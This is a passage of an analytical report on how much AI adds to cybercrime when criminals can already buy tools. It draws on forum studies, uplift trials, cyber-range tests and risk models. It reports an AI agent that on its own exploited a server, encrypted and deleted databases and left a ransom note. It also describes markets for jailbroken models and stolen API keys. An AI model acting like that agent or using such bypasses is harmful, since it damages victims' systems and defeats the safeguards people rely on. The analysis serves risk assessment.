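| AI raises success only | 200 | 5 | 0.271 | $100,000 | $27.1 million |
| AI raises volume only | 300 | 8 | 0.090 | $100,000 | $21.7 million |
| AI raises both | 300 | 8 | 0.271 | $100,000 | $65.0 million |

The third row could describe an AI model that gives attackers only what they could already buy, but at a lower price. The model doesn't improve any single attack, yet annual harm more than doubles. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for the increase in the chance of success and "volume uplift" for the increase in the number of attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish "capability uplift" from "throughput uplift".

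When attackers can buy tools, the uplift from AI tends to shift from success per attack to the number of attacks. A bought product that already works 95% of the time can improve by only about 5%, while the number of attempts has no such ceiling. For example, Murray and colleagues estimate that with the AI models of late 2025, attackers who bought credentials gained nothing in success per attack but had one of the largest gains in volume.

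Multiplying the factors can overstate harm because they affect each other. The newcomers would probably be less skilled, and if they succeeded only 10% of the time, harm in the last row would be about $51 million instead of $65 million. Established groups may also not want to make more attempts, and the experts at the workshop disagreed about whether the extra attention this would draw would be too risky. Hughes and colleagues expect that more automation would make criminals compete harder for infected machines, servers, payment services and customers. Defenders would also respond, and Murray and colleagues' models don't include that response.

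### When suppliers use AI

The people who sell to an attacker can use AI too, which the comparison so far has left out by holding the market fixed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls this "capability packaging". It forecasts that many criminals will never find a new flaw themselves but may use services in which AI writes phishing kits, adapts public exploits and guides them through a network. Hughes and colleagues go further and describe a hypothetical extreme, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could run, but they found little sign that AI had yet disrupted the market.

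This makes the market baseline depend on the date. In the worked example, suppose a supplier uses a new AI model to sell guided help with network intrusion, which raises a buyer's chance of success at that stage from 0.1 to 0.2. His overall chance using the market alone rises from 0.090 to 0.181. Using the model directly would raise it further, to 0.271. The buyer therefore gets half of the model's total effect through the supplier, even if the AI company refuses him an account.

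An evaluator who takes the later market as the baseline would credit the model with the other half only. To measure everything that a release adds, the evaluator should compare the market before the release with the market and direct use after it:

Total effect of release = H(A and later market) − H(earlier market)

If the supplier could have built the same service with an older model, the service belongs in the baseline and should not count as uplift from the new model. The evaluator needs to know which model a service runs on, and sellers have reasons to hide this. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 investigation of 212 services that sold access to jailbroken language models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. All 212 ran on only eight underlying services. If the market still has that structure, a single developer's safeguards could affect many criminal products.

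Suppliers' use of AI can also help people who buy ordinary goods. A broker who finds vulnerable networks more cheaply may lower his prices, and his customers benefit without knowing that AI was involved. The resulting harm is hard to estimate because most of it occurs after the sale. When Murray and colleagues modelled an access broker, they had to make rough assumptions about how often buyers used stolen credentials for ransomware attacks. They suggest linking the broker's model to a model of the buyer's attack. Simply adding the two models' totals could count the same ransomware attack twice.

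### The argument that criminals can already buy everything

If criminals can already buy everything a model offers, releasing the model should add little risk. Hughes and colleagues add that AI may cost criminals more than the simple scripts that already fit their businesses. They found that people with little skill got less use from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda show why this argument can hold even when AI scores high on a capability test. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, phrased to sound innocent, and put them to three leading 2024 models. The models complied at least 90% of the time and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk only moderate, because the models sped up known techniques but didn't enable a complete novice to carry out a whole attack. They recommend that risk assessments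 include costs and compare AI with the tools attackers already use. They based their risk judgement on reasoning and didn't test the models against bought tools, and the accuracy figures are now out of date.

The argument's weakest point is its claim that criminals can buy everything. They can easily buy logins and ransomware, but the LockBit and Conti records suggest that an affiliate still needs skill to work through an unfamiliar network. A buyer without that skill gains a lot from a model that provides it, and he gains more because the logins and ransomware are cheap.

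*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives a different reply, which holds even if AI offers no new ability. It argues that a shortage of skilled attackers limits cybercrime today, while vulnerable companies are plentiful. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Many of these companies are safe mainly because attacking them isn't worth the labour. If an attack costs $6,000 and brings in $5,500 on average, criminals have no financial reason to attempt it. If the cost falls by $600, the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on similar targets that other criminals had rejected. The definition of marginal risk in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* covers this effect, since it includes existing threats that AI amplifies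 as well as new ones.

This reply depends on AI reducing the labour that is scarce. The phishing figures suggest it may not, because easier writing didn't obviously produce more attacks. The scarce labour may also be running the business rather than coding. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, it solved 12 of 50 hacking challenges and none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI was giving attackers more speed and scale rather than disruptive new abilities, which fits Murphy and Stone's account. But that model was much weaker than Mythos, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

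Even if the argument holds when a model is released, it may not hold later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm an open model could cause later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still bypass a model's safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. The framework proposes deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. A much better version of an open model would clearly be one trigger. The arrest of a major criminal supplier should be another, because it weakens the market baseline and so increases the uplift from the same model.

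## Whether criminals use AI in place of bought tools

If criminals are using AI to make tools they would otherwise buy, there should be some trace of this on the forums where they trade and ask for help. Hughes and colleagues, of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched three years of forum discussions and found little sign of it, especially among low-skilled members, who got more use from ready-made scripts. Reports from later in 2026 describe more ambitious uses of AI, but few establish what the attacker would otherwise have bought.

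### How the Cambridge study worked

The study used the centre's CrimeBB archive of more than 100 million posts, which goes back over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model). They kept the whole thread whenever a word matched, which produced 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were left with 97,895. The search words also included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

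A program that groups similar texts sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Those 11 never had more than 100 threads in a month, but this count is too low, because the program assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads in six forum sections devoted to AI.

The main findings therefore come from two researchers' reading. They sorted 3,203 threads into themes, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The researchers had picked 300 of the threads at random and 300 by topic, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. About 80% of the model's choices were relevant, but it almost always failed at finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The threads it picked were mostly about coding, which was misleading on its own because the random threads showed that other uses were more common. The study can't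 establish what percentage of novices benefited from AI.

### What AI replaced on the forums

In coding, AI mostly replaced help that was already free. Forum members used chatbots instead of searching for error messages, consulting cheat sheets or pasting code from help sites. The people who benefited could usually program already, and many were describing their day jobs or hobbies rather than crimes. Several said users have to understand code well enough to spot what is broken in the model's answer.

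Members kept using pre-made scripts for malware and other criminal software. Developers sell these scripts at first and often give them away once they work less well. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. They also found no market for AI agents that could set up servers, manage botnets or cash out stolen money.

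AI did replace some ready-made goods in low-level moneymaking schemes. People who run spam websites for advertising income used it to write articles, and romance scammers used it to produce pictures, voices and messages. But the website owners still put the articles into pre-made templates, and most schemes needed a lot of manual editing. One common scheme, selling AI-written ebooks, often earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

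Newcomers didn't treat chatbots as a full replacement for other hackers either. They valued the company and shared identity of a forum as much as the knowledge they could get there. An evaluator may therefore overestimate how many novices would swap a forum for a private AI tutor.

Hughes and colleagues compare these findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", the crime-gang-in-a-box mentioned earlier, AI agents automate whole criminal services. In "Vibercrime", AI gives modest help with coding and administration, and the market keeps its present structure. Skilled programmers maintain more projects, and beginners release many fragile products that they don't understand. The Stand-Alone Complex would replace many purchases, while Vibercrime would mainly save attackers labour. The forums showed weak signs of both. The coding help was closer to Vibercrime, and the spam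 websites and bots faintly resembled the Stand-Alone Complex.

Safeguards may partly explain the slow adoption. From late 2024, members complained that methods for bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Criminals who need a tool for months therefore have good reason to prefer a script that will keep working.

### What the forums leave out

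Anyone can join the forums in the archive, so the study gives little information about invite-only groups and large ransomware gangs. Some communities may also have moved to Discord or Telegram. Criminals who have found a profitable use for AI have little reason to tell their competitors, and people who describe their own productivity often misjudge it.

Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI tools worked well, somebody would be selling them, or at least guides to using them. This is a good argument about suppliers, but a weaker one about attackers who make their own tools. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products. Criminals don't need a criminal seller for a tool that anyone can get from a mainstream company, so they could adopt it widely without creating a new market.

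The study's data also end four months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its conclusions apply to the models of 2025, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could spread in 2026.

### Criminal AI products

Criminals can also buy AI itself. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), sellers offer chatbots without safeguards, collections of prompts, stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, which let the thief run a model at the victim's expense. FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023. Smaller brands charge a few dozen dollars for basic membership, and the most elaborate systems cost thousands. Rapid7 warns that these prices are volatile and that some sellers are scammers.

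Most of these products contain little original technology. The security company ThreatDown traced the suppliers behind four of them, WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* that their storefronts depended on mainstream companies, and that most criminal AI products were jailbroken versions of ordinary models, resold access to them, or fakes. The apparent developers of one such product had already described it, on a forum that Hughes and colleagues read, as just an unrestricted ChatGPT built on a free model.

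Free models limit what these sellers can charge. GhostGPT costs $50 a week, while ThreatDown found more than 6,644 freely downloadable models with their safeguards removed. People downloaded them tens of millions of times in 30 days, although many of those people were surely not criminals. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take expertise and computing power to run. Rapid7 finds that free tools and stolen accounts are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

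A FraudGPT subscriber might use the chatbot to write phishing pages instead of buying them. But Rapid7 says the value of the expensive products depends partly on how well they work with phishing kits, infostealers and ransomware services, which suggests that their customers keep buying those too.

The price of a criminal AI product can also roughly indicate how well mainstream safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues describe a service that sold AI-made nude images of real people for $1 each, and suggest tracking such prices over time. Few people would pay the seller if a popular chatbot made the images on request. A fall in the price could therefore mean that safeguards have weakened, even if demand for the images has not fallen.

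### The agent-run ransomware attack

The most cited case of AI replacing criminal labour comes from a single cloud security company, Sysdig. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER* on 1 July that a language model had carried out an entire extortion operation. He believed this was the first documented case. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer.

The AI agent entered a server through a publicly known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys, then logged in to a second server that held the victim's production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 pieces of code. When a login it had set up failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. Clark infers from this speed and from the explanatory comments throughout the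 code that a model was making the decisions.

The agent replaced some of what an affiliate would normally rent or do himself. It used the database's own encryption function, so JadePuffer didn't need a ransomware operator's software. It also did the work inside the network that LockBit's affiliates had to do themselves, and it got into the first server through a publicly documented flaw, without a broker.

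The agent didn't supply everything the attack needed. It logged in to the database with an administrator's password, but Clark never saw it find the password and says the origin is unknown. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* says this suggests that a person got the password from an earlier break-in. The person could instead have bought it, in which case the attack still depended on the criminal market at its most important stage. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had also chosen the victim and set up the servers for controlling the attack and receiving stolen data.

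The agent's ransomware was much worse than rented ransomware. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so victims who paid could not have recovered their files. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming manuals, which the model may have copied. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't rule out that the attacker owns it. The victim had no way of knowing that the key was lost and might still have paid, so Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut* goes too far when it concludes that the attack could not have produced a payout. Still, a criminal who never restores files would find it hard to stay in business, because later victims would learn not to pay.

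Clark argues that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. The case supports him on destroying data, since the databases were destroyed even though Walton, quoted by Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, thinks the person behind the attack was unskilled. It doesn't support him on extortion, which requires the attacker to reliably return the files and collect the money.

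Axios writes that the agents negotiated with the victim, but Clark's original report describes only a ransom note. Brandefense (2026) points out that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the case. The first server may have been a decoy set up to study attackers, since Clark mentions text "planted" for the agent to read and a file saved "inside the jail". If so, the agent's easy entry is weak evidence of how it would do against a company trying to keep it out.

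JadePuffer returned to the same server in July with better ransomware. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a finished program called ENCFORGE that attacks about 180 types of file, many of them used to store AI models. It lets the attacker recover the encryption key, which corrects the worst mistake of the first attack. The agent still had to get the program out of a restricted part of the server, and it wrote and revised six scripts for this in under five and a half minutes. Clark found no evidence of stolen data and no website for publishing it, although many ransomware services offer both data theft and a leak site.

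Clark doesn't establish who wrote ENCFORGE or whether JadePuffer bought it, but within weeks the attacker had moved from code improvised by an agent to a reusable tool. Forum members in the Cambridge study also preferred reusable tools. An attacker with a working program doesn't have to create a new one for each victim and risk losing the key each time. In this second attack, AI supplemented a prepared tool rather than replacing it.

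### Other cases from 2026

The other cases can be sorted by what the attacker would probably have used without AI. The third column of the table is partly inference, because investigators usually describe what the attacker did and rarely what he would otherwise have done.

| Case | What AI did | What it probably replaced | What the attacker still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit found by Google, May 2026 (Sivesind) | Helped criminals develop a zero-day that gets past a second login check | A bought exploit or a hired developer | Probably victims' passwords |
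| The Gentlemen, a ransomware group (Blackpoint Cyber) | Helped with code, research and documents | The members' own labour | People to direct the attacks |
| Avalon, a set of attack tools that includes ransomware (Blackpoint Cyber) | Apparently helped to build it | Hired programmers or bought malware | A way into each network |
| Attack on a company's cloud systems (Axios) | Cut weeks of work to 72 hours | The attacker's own labour, or partners | Not stated |
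| Attack on a Mexican water utility (Sivesind) | Recognised an industrial control system and suggested attacking it | Expert knowledge the attacker lacked | The ability to get into that system, which he failed to do |

Google's case is the best evidence of AI replacing a purchase, because exploits of this kind are bought and sold, though Google stopped the campaign before the criminals could use the exploit widely. The case doesn't show that they would otherwise have bought one. If they couldn't have afforded a zero-day, or no broker would have dealt with them, AI gave them something new. The exploit also suggests that they were still buying passwords, since getting past a second login check is most useful to someone who already has the password.

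Leaked internal conversations provide unusually direct evidence about the Gentlemen. AI had become an everyday productivity tool for the group, but it didn't direct attacks. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI complements cybercrime services by saving time and effort. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign followed the same pattern.

In the water utility case, AI may not have replaced anything the attacker would otherwise have bought. He had already broken into several Mexican government organisations, and Claude identified the control system without being asked. He had no background in industrial systems and probably would not have looked for a specialist to hire. If the attack had succeeded, most of the harm would have counted as uplift under either an unaided or a market baseline.

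Security companies chose these cases because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are. Axios reports that the barriers to adopting AI are falling because open models are getting better, underground sellers offer more AI services, and hackers are getting used to adding AI to their existing methods. Of these changes, only better open models would clearly reduce purchases. Paying underground sellers for AI services is itself a kind of purchase, and hackers who keep their existing methods will presumably keep buying what those methods require.

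### The forecast that network access will lose value

Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at TrendAI, expects AI to hurt initial access brokers in particular. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he told a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that AI tools such as Artex let attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities so quickly that any exposed system with a flaw "will be compromised". Attackers would then have less reason to pay brokers for access. He expects brokers to turn to selling ransomware groups privilege escalation, which means gaining control of more powerful accounts inside a network.

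This is a forecast for 2027 and after. McArdle said ransomware groups had so far used AI mainly for speed and efficiency, for instance to find the most valuable files and, in some groups, to open negotiations. They were still buying from brokers.

The forecast is most plausible for access that brokers get through software flaws. If an affiliate can use AI to exploit a company's outdated firewall in an hour, he won't pay $500 for the same access. But brokers also sell stolen logins, and finding flaws faster doesn't produce passwords. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common root cause of ransomware attacks for three years in Sophos's surveys, but not in the latest one. ThreatDown still considers stolen credentials the dominant way in. AI-assisted exploitation could lower the price of logins indirectly, because few people will pay much for a login to a company they can break into for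 free. This doesn't apply to companies that patch promptly but have careless employees.

What McArdle expects brokers to do next is also in tension with his prediction that AI will speed up the steps after entry. If those steps include privilege escalation, ransomware groups will have little reason to pay brokers for it, and JadePuffer's agent had already created its own administrator account on one of the victim's systems. Brokers could count on selling privilege escalation only if AI turned out to be much better at getting into networks than at taking control of them.

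### What a fall in prices would prove

Average prices for basic access fell by about two-thirds between early 2023 and early 2026, before the tools McArdle describes could have had much effect. A further fall would fit his forecast, but also several other explanations. The table shows what to expect under each one. "Comparable access" means the same type of account at companies of similar size in similar countries, which keeps changes in quality out of the comparison.

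| Possible cause | Price of comparable access | Number of sales | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI instead of buying | Falls, first where outdated software gives the access | Falls | Ransomware groups break into more victims themselves |
| Brokers use AI to find more victims | Falls | Rises | Each broker offers more networks |
| A surplus of stolen logins | Falls, mainly for access based on logins | Rises or holds steady | Prices recover when police disrupt an infostealer |
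| Brokers move their best goods to private sales | Roughly unchanged | Falls in public, but not overall | Payments to brokers hold up |
| Police seize a forum | Rises if sellers leave, falls if buyers do | Falls, at least for a time | A sudden change on the date of the seizure |

The number of sales is the most useful figure to collect alongside the price. Suppose brokers make 1,000 sales of access in a year at $500 each, for a total of $500,000, and the price of comparable access falls to $300 the next year. If attackers are replacing brokers with AI and sales drop to 600, brokers receive $180,000. If a surplus of logins has made access cheaper and sales rise to 1,700, they receive $510,000. The price is the same in both cases, but payments to brokers, which Chainalysis already traces, differ by a factor of almost three. An analyst could not identify the cause from payments alone, because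 police action can also reduce them and brokers can switch to currencies that are harder to trace.

Steady prices would not disprove substitution either. AI could let some attackers do without brokers while bringing in newcomers who need them, and the two effects could cancel out. To detect this, investigators would have to record how each intrusion began and, where they can, whether the intruder had bought the access.

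Police seizures could provide a better test than waiting for prices to move. When a forum closes, access suddenly becomes harder for its customers to buy. If AI is a good substitute for bought access, they should keep attacking at nearly the same rate and break into more of their victims by exploiting flaws; otherwise, their attacks should fall until they find new sellers. Researchers would still need to check whether these customers were buying access privately. Leaked conversations, like those from The Gentlemen, could show directly whether a group had considered buying access and decided against it.

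McArdle's second prediction can also be tested. If brokers do turn to privilege escalation, administrator access should make up more of the listings than the 32.1% Rapid7 found in late 2025, and its price should hold while ordinary access gets cheaper. If both prices fall and sales fall too, AI is probably replacing more of the brokers' work than he expects.

### Why victims' surveys don't answer the question

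A widely quoted figure of 84% comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by the security company Semperis. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes it as the share of surveyed victims whose attackers had used AI. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes it as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". The two shares can differ because 69% of victims had suffered more than one attack. If 100 victims suffered 300 attacks in total, and 84 of those victims each saw AI in only one attack, the share of attacks that used AI would be 28%.

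Victims also can't easily tell whether an attacker used AI, because a skilled person could have produced the same fluent phishing email or fast intrusion. Axios notes that attackers occasionally leave a prompt in the malware, which is good evidence of AI use. The survey also found that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems in 44% of cases. If the 84% includes those cases, it counts some attacks in which the criminals may not have used AI.

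Even if the 84% figure were accurate, it would not show what AI had replaced. It would be the same whether all of those attackers still bought logins and rented ransomware or none of them did. "In some way" covers anything from translating a ransom note to running the whole attack.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, asked a question closer to uplift in a survey of 953 security professionals in March and April 2026. Of the organisations affected by ransomware, 65% said that AI had made the attack more effective. To judge that, a victim would have to know how well the same criminals would have done without AI, including what they could have bought instead. Surveys are more reliable on things that victims experience themselves, such as whether they paid a ransom and how much. To learn what alternatives attackers had, researchers need evidence from the attackers' side, such as leaked chats,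 seized servers and payment records.

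## The baselines used in trials, capability tests and risk models

In an experiment, researchers give some participants an AI model, withhold it from others, and decide what else everyone can use. Because they set the alternative to AI themselves, they don't have to find out what attackers would have done without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

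### RAND's randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Only half could use AI models. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a whole attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

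On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by an estimated 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. These estimates were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

A gain of 18 percentage points can fail a significance test if the groups are small. Suppose each group had 40 novices, of whom 30% finished without AI and 48% finished with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. That range includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate, so the result wouldn't show that AI is useless to novices.

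Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true speedup for a given novice could be more than 2.2 times.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Criminals can get some of this help without AI, so giving the control group a manual like Conti's might have narrowed the gap. Motivation is harder to buy, and in a risk model it would mostly affect the number of attackers.

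Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up questions. The trial therefore measured AI with its safeguards on. An attacker with an equally capable model without safeguards would probably gain more.

### What the control group could use

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual. The first three are clear for RAND's trial, in which researchers gave 2025 chatbots to novices and technical people and recorded whether they completed attack chains. The counterfactual is less clear because the summary by Aguirre and colleagues describes the control groups only as having no AI access.

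That leaves open whether the control participants could search the web, download public exploit code or use standard security-testing software. If they could, the 18 points are uplift over the unaided baseline, but if not, some of the gain may come from information a search engine would have supplied. The summary doesn't mention purchases, real or simulated.

Even without purchases, a randomised trial can isolate the AI model's effect better than crime records can. Researchers assign the model at random, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the model if it is too large to be explained by chance. They can also see which tasks the model helped with and which people it helped most.

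Such a trial can't show whether a novice would have paid someone else to do the step he found difficult, or how much money AI would have saved him. It also provides little evidence about how many people would turn to crime, because volunteers attempt the tasks researchers give them. Nor can it show whether AI is more useful to someone who already has a stolen login and rented ransomware. In the worked example earlier, AI raised the chance of success by 0.070 for people who bought nothing and by 0.181 for buyers, and even a perfect trial without purchases would measure only the first increase.

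### A four-arm trial with simulated purchases

Researchers could measure both effects by varying AI and purchases separately. They would assign each participant at random to one of four groups.

| Group | AI model | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| AI only | Yes | No |
| Market only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

All four groups would have the same web access and free tools. Uplift over the unaided baseline is the success rate of the "AI only" group minus that of the "neither" group. Uplift over the market baseline is the success rate of the "both" group minus that of the "market only" group. Comparing the two would show whether AI and purchases are complements or substitutes.

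Researchers could create logins for a laboratory network, write a harmless program that stands in for ransomware, and give participants play money and a price list, so nobody would need to buy anything from real criminals. With the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, a participant could afford ordinary access at about $440 but not administrator access at about $8,000. Some logins should fail and some sellers should cheat, as in real markets.

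Participants should be free to buy nothing, as real attackers are, so the researchers would have to compare everyone in each group, including those who buy nothing. If they compared only buyers, they could mistake the skill of those who shop well for an effect of the market.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. Suppose the true success rates match the worked example, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the market uplift, they need about 67 people in each of the two groups with a market. To detect the difference between the two kinds of uplift, they need about 225 people in each of the four groups, because the random variation of all four groups affects the result. That is about 900 people in total, whereas RAND had 157.

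A team with RAND's resources could still run a useful two-group version, giving everyone the simulated market and choosing at random who also gets AI. This wouldn't measure how much AI helps people without the market, but other trials already estimate that.

### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) retested the same challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung. In the original trial, people had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

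Sperisen and colleagues point out that beginners used to need code from more skilled programmers even to exploit known flaws, but Claude Code can write and run it on request. Much of the code it replaces was free, so beginners benefit more from saving time and having a wider choice of flaws to exploit than from saving money.

The follow-up had no novice participants, so it shows what agents can do when researchers operate them. Some novices might fail to install Claude Code or give up when it hangs. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become a smaller obstacle, though, partly because chatbots can help with it.

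If novices could match the researchers' results, the baseline would matter even more than it did in the original trial. Nearly everyone with AI would succeed, so the uplift would depend almost entirely on the control group's success rate. It would be close to 100 percentage points if the control group had no help and almost all of them failed, but about 40 points if they could buy tools and 60% succeeded. A better model could hardly change either figure, because the AI group would have almost no room to improve.

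### Tests with no human control group

A speaker from AISI explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short time to examine a model before its release. In these tests the model works alone, and no group of people attempts the same tasks for comparison. The tests therefore measure capability. To measure uplift, an evaluator still has to estimate what an attacker could have done without the model.

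AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. Its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a person would need about 20 hours of work to complete it. This estimate doesn't show how many people would succeed.

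Mythos was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. The other range simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps.

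The Last Ones covers much of the work that access brokers and ransomware operators leave to the affiliate, including exploring an unfamiliar network and taking control of it. It ends with a level of control similar to the domain administrator access that brokers sell. The *Cyber Weapon Index*, a test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, measures how far a model can get from initial access to domain administrator control. These results are the best evidence so far that AI can supply the skill that buyers of cheap logins and rented ransomware usually lack.

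Real companies are harder targets than AISI's range, which has no defenders who respond to an attack. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. At a real company, a failed first attempt might alert the security team and make the other four useless. For this reason, Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, although this would make the tests more complex and expensive.

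Taking over a network is also only part of an extortion attack. The affiliate still has to find valuable data, deal with backups, negotiate and collect the money. A model that completes the range could therefore replace a skilled intruder without replacing the ransomware operator, and demand for the operator's services could rise.

Evaluators could measure how much bought access helps an AI agent without recruiting anyone. They could run each model in a cyber range once from outside the network and once from an ordinary employee's account, like one a broker might sell, and compare the results. Sperisen and colleagues saw something similar by accident when one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target.

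The attacker's budget affects the result too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used during a test, so each doubling brought roughly the same improvement, and AISI saw no plateau. A novice with $1,000 has to divide it between computing and purchases. A $440 login that lets an agent skip several steps may be a better use of the money than more computing.

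AISI's scores are more directly useful for a post-AI baseline. The first version of Mythos added an average of six steps for someone who can already use Opus 4.6. An attacker whom AI companies would ban can still download open models, so the right baseline for that attacker is the best open model rather than Opus 4.6. In July 2026, AISI published tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

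### How SaferAI built its risk models

A test score, even with a good baseline, doesn't show how much harm AI would cause in a year. Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, try to estimate this with nine risk models.

The study combined types of attacker, target and method, then selected nine combinations that were realistic and had occurred often. It included only scenarios in which AI was expected to provide a non-negligible benefit, so its finding that AI increased risk in seven of the nine doesn't show how often AI would increase risk across all cyberattacks.

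Next, they used historical data to estimate each scenario's four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage), assuming AI gives attackers negligible help. If AI had already helped with some of the recorded attacks, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

They then linked the factors to two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for a model to find, exploit or patch. For each factor, experts estimated its value if AI could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Writing B for that level and s₁ to sₙ for the tactics the attack requires, the chance of success is:

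P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each term is the chance of completing one tactic, given success at the previous one. A simulation then drew values for all four factors thousands of times from the ranges the experts considered plausible, which produced a distribution of annual losses.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

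Murray and colleagues tested this shortcut on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the uplift figures for those scenarios are too low.

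### Where purchases enter the nine models

Only one scenario begins with a purchase, and another describes a seller. In the rest, purchases can be reflected only in the historical data. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how criminals and states usually operate.

| Scenario | Method | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Deceptive messages and business email fraud | Implicit: attackers could already buy phishing kits |
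| OC2 data breach | Bought credentials, then data theft and extortion | Explicit: the attacker is a buyer |
| OC2 access broker | Phishing and infostealers | Explicit: the attacker is a seller |
| OC3 denial of service | Flooding a service with traffic | Implicit: attackers could already rent botnets |
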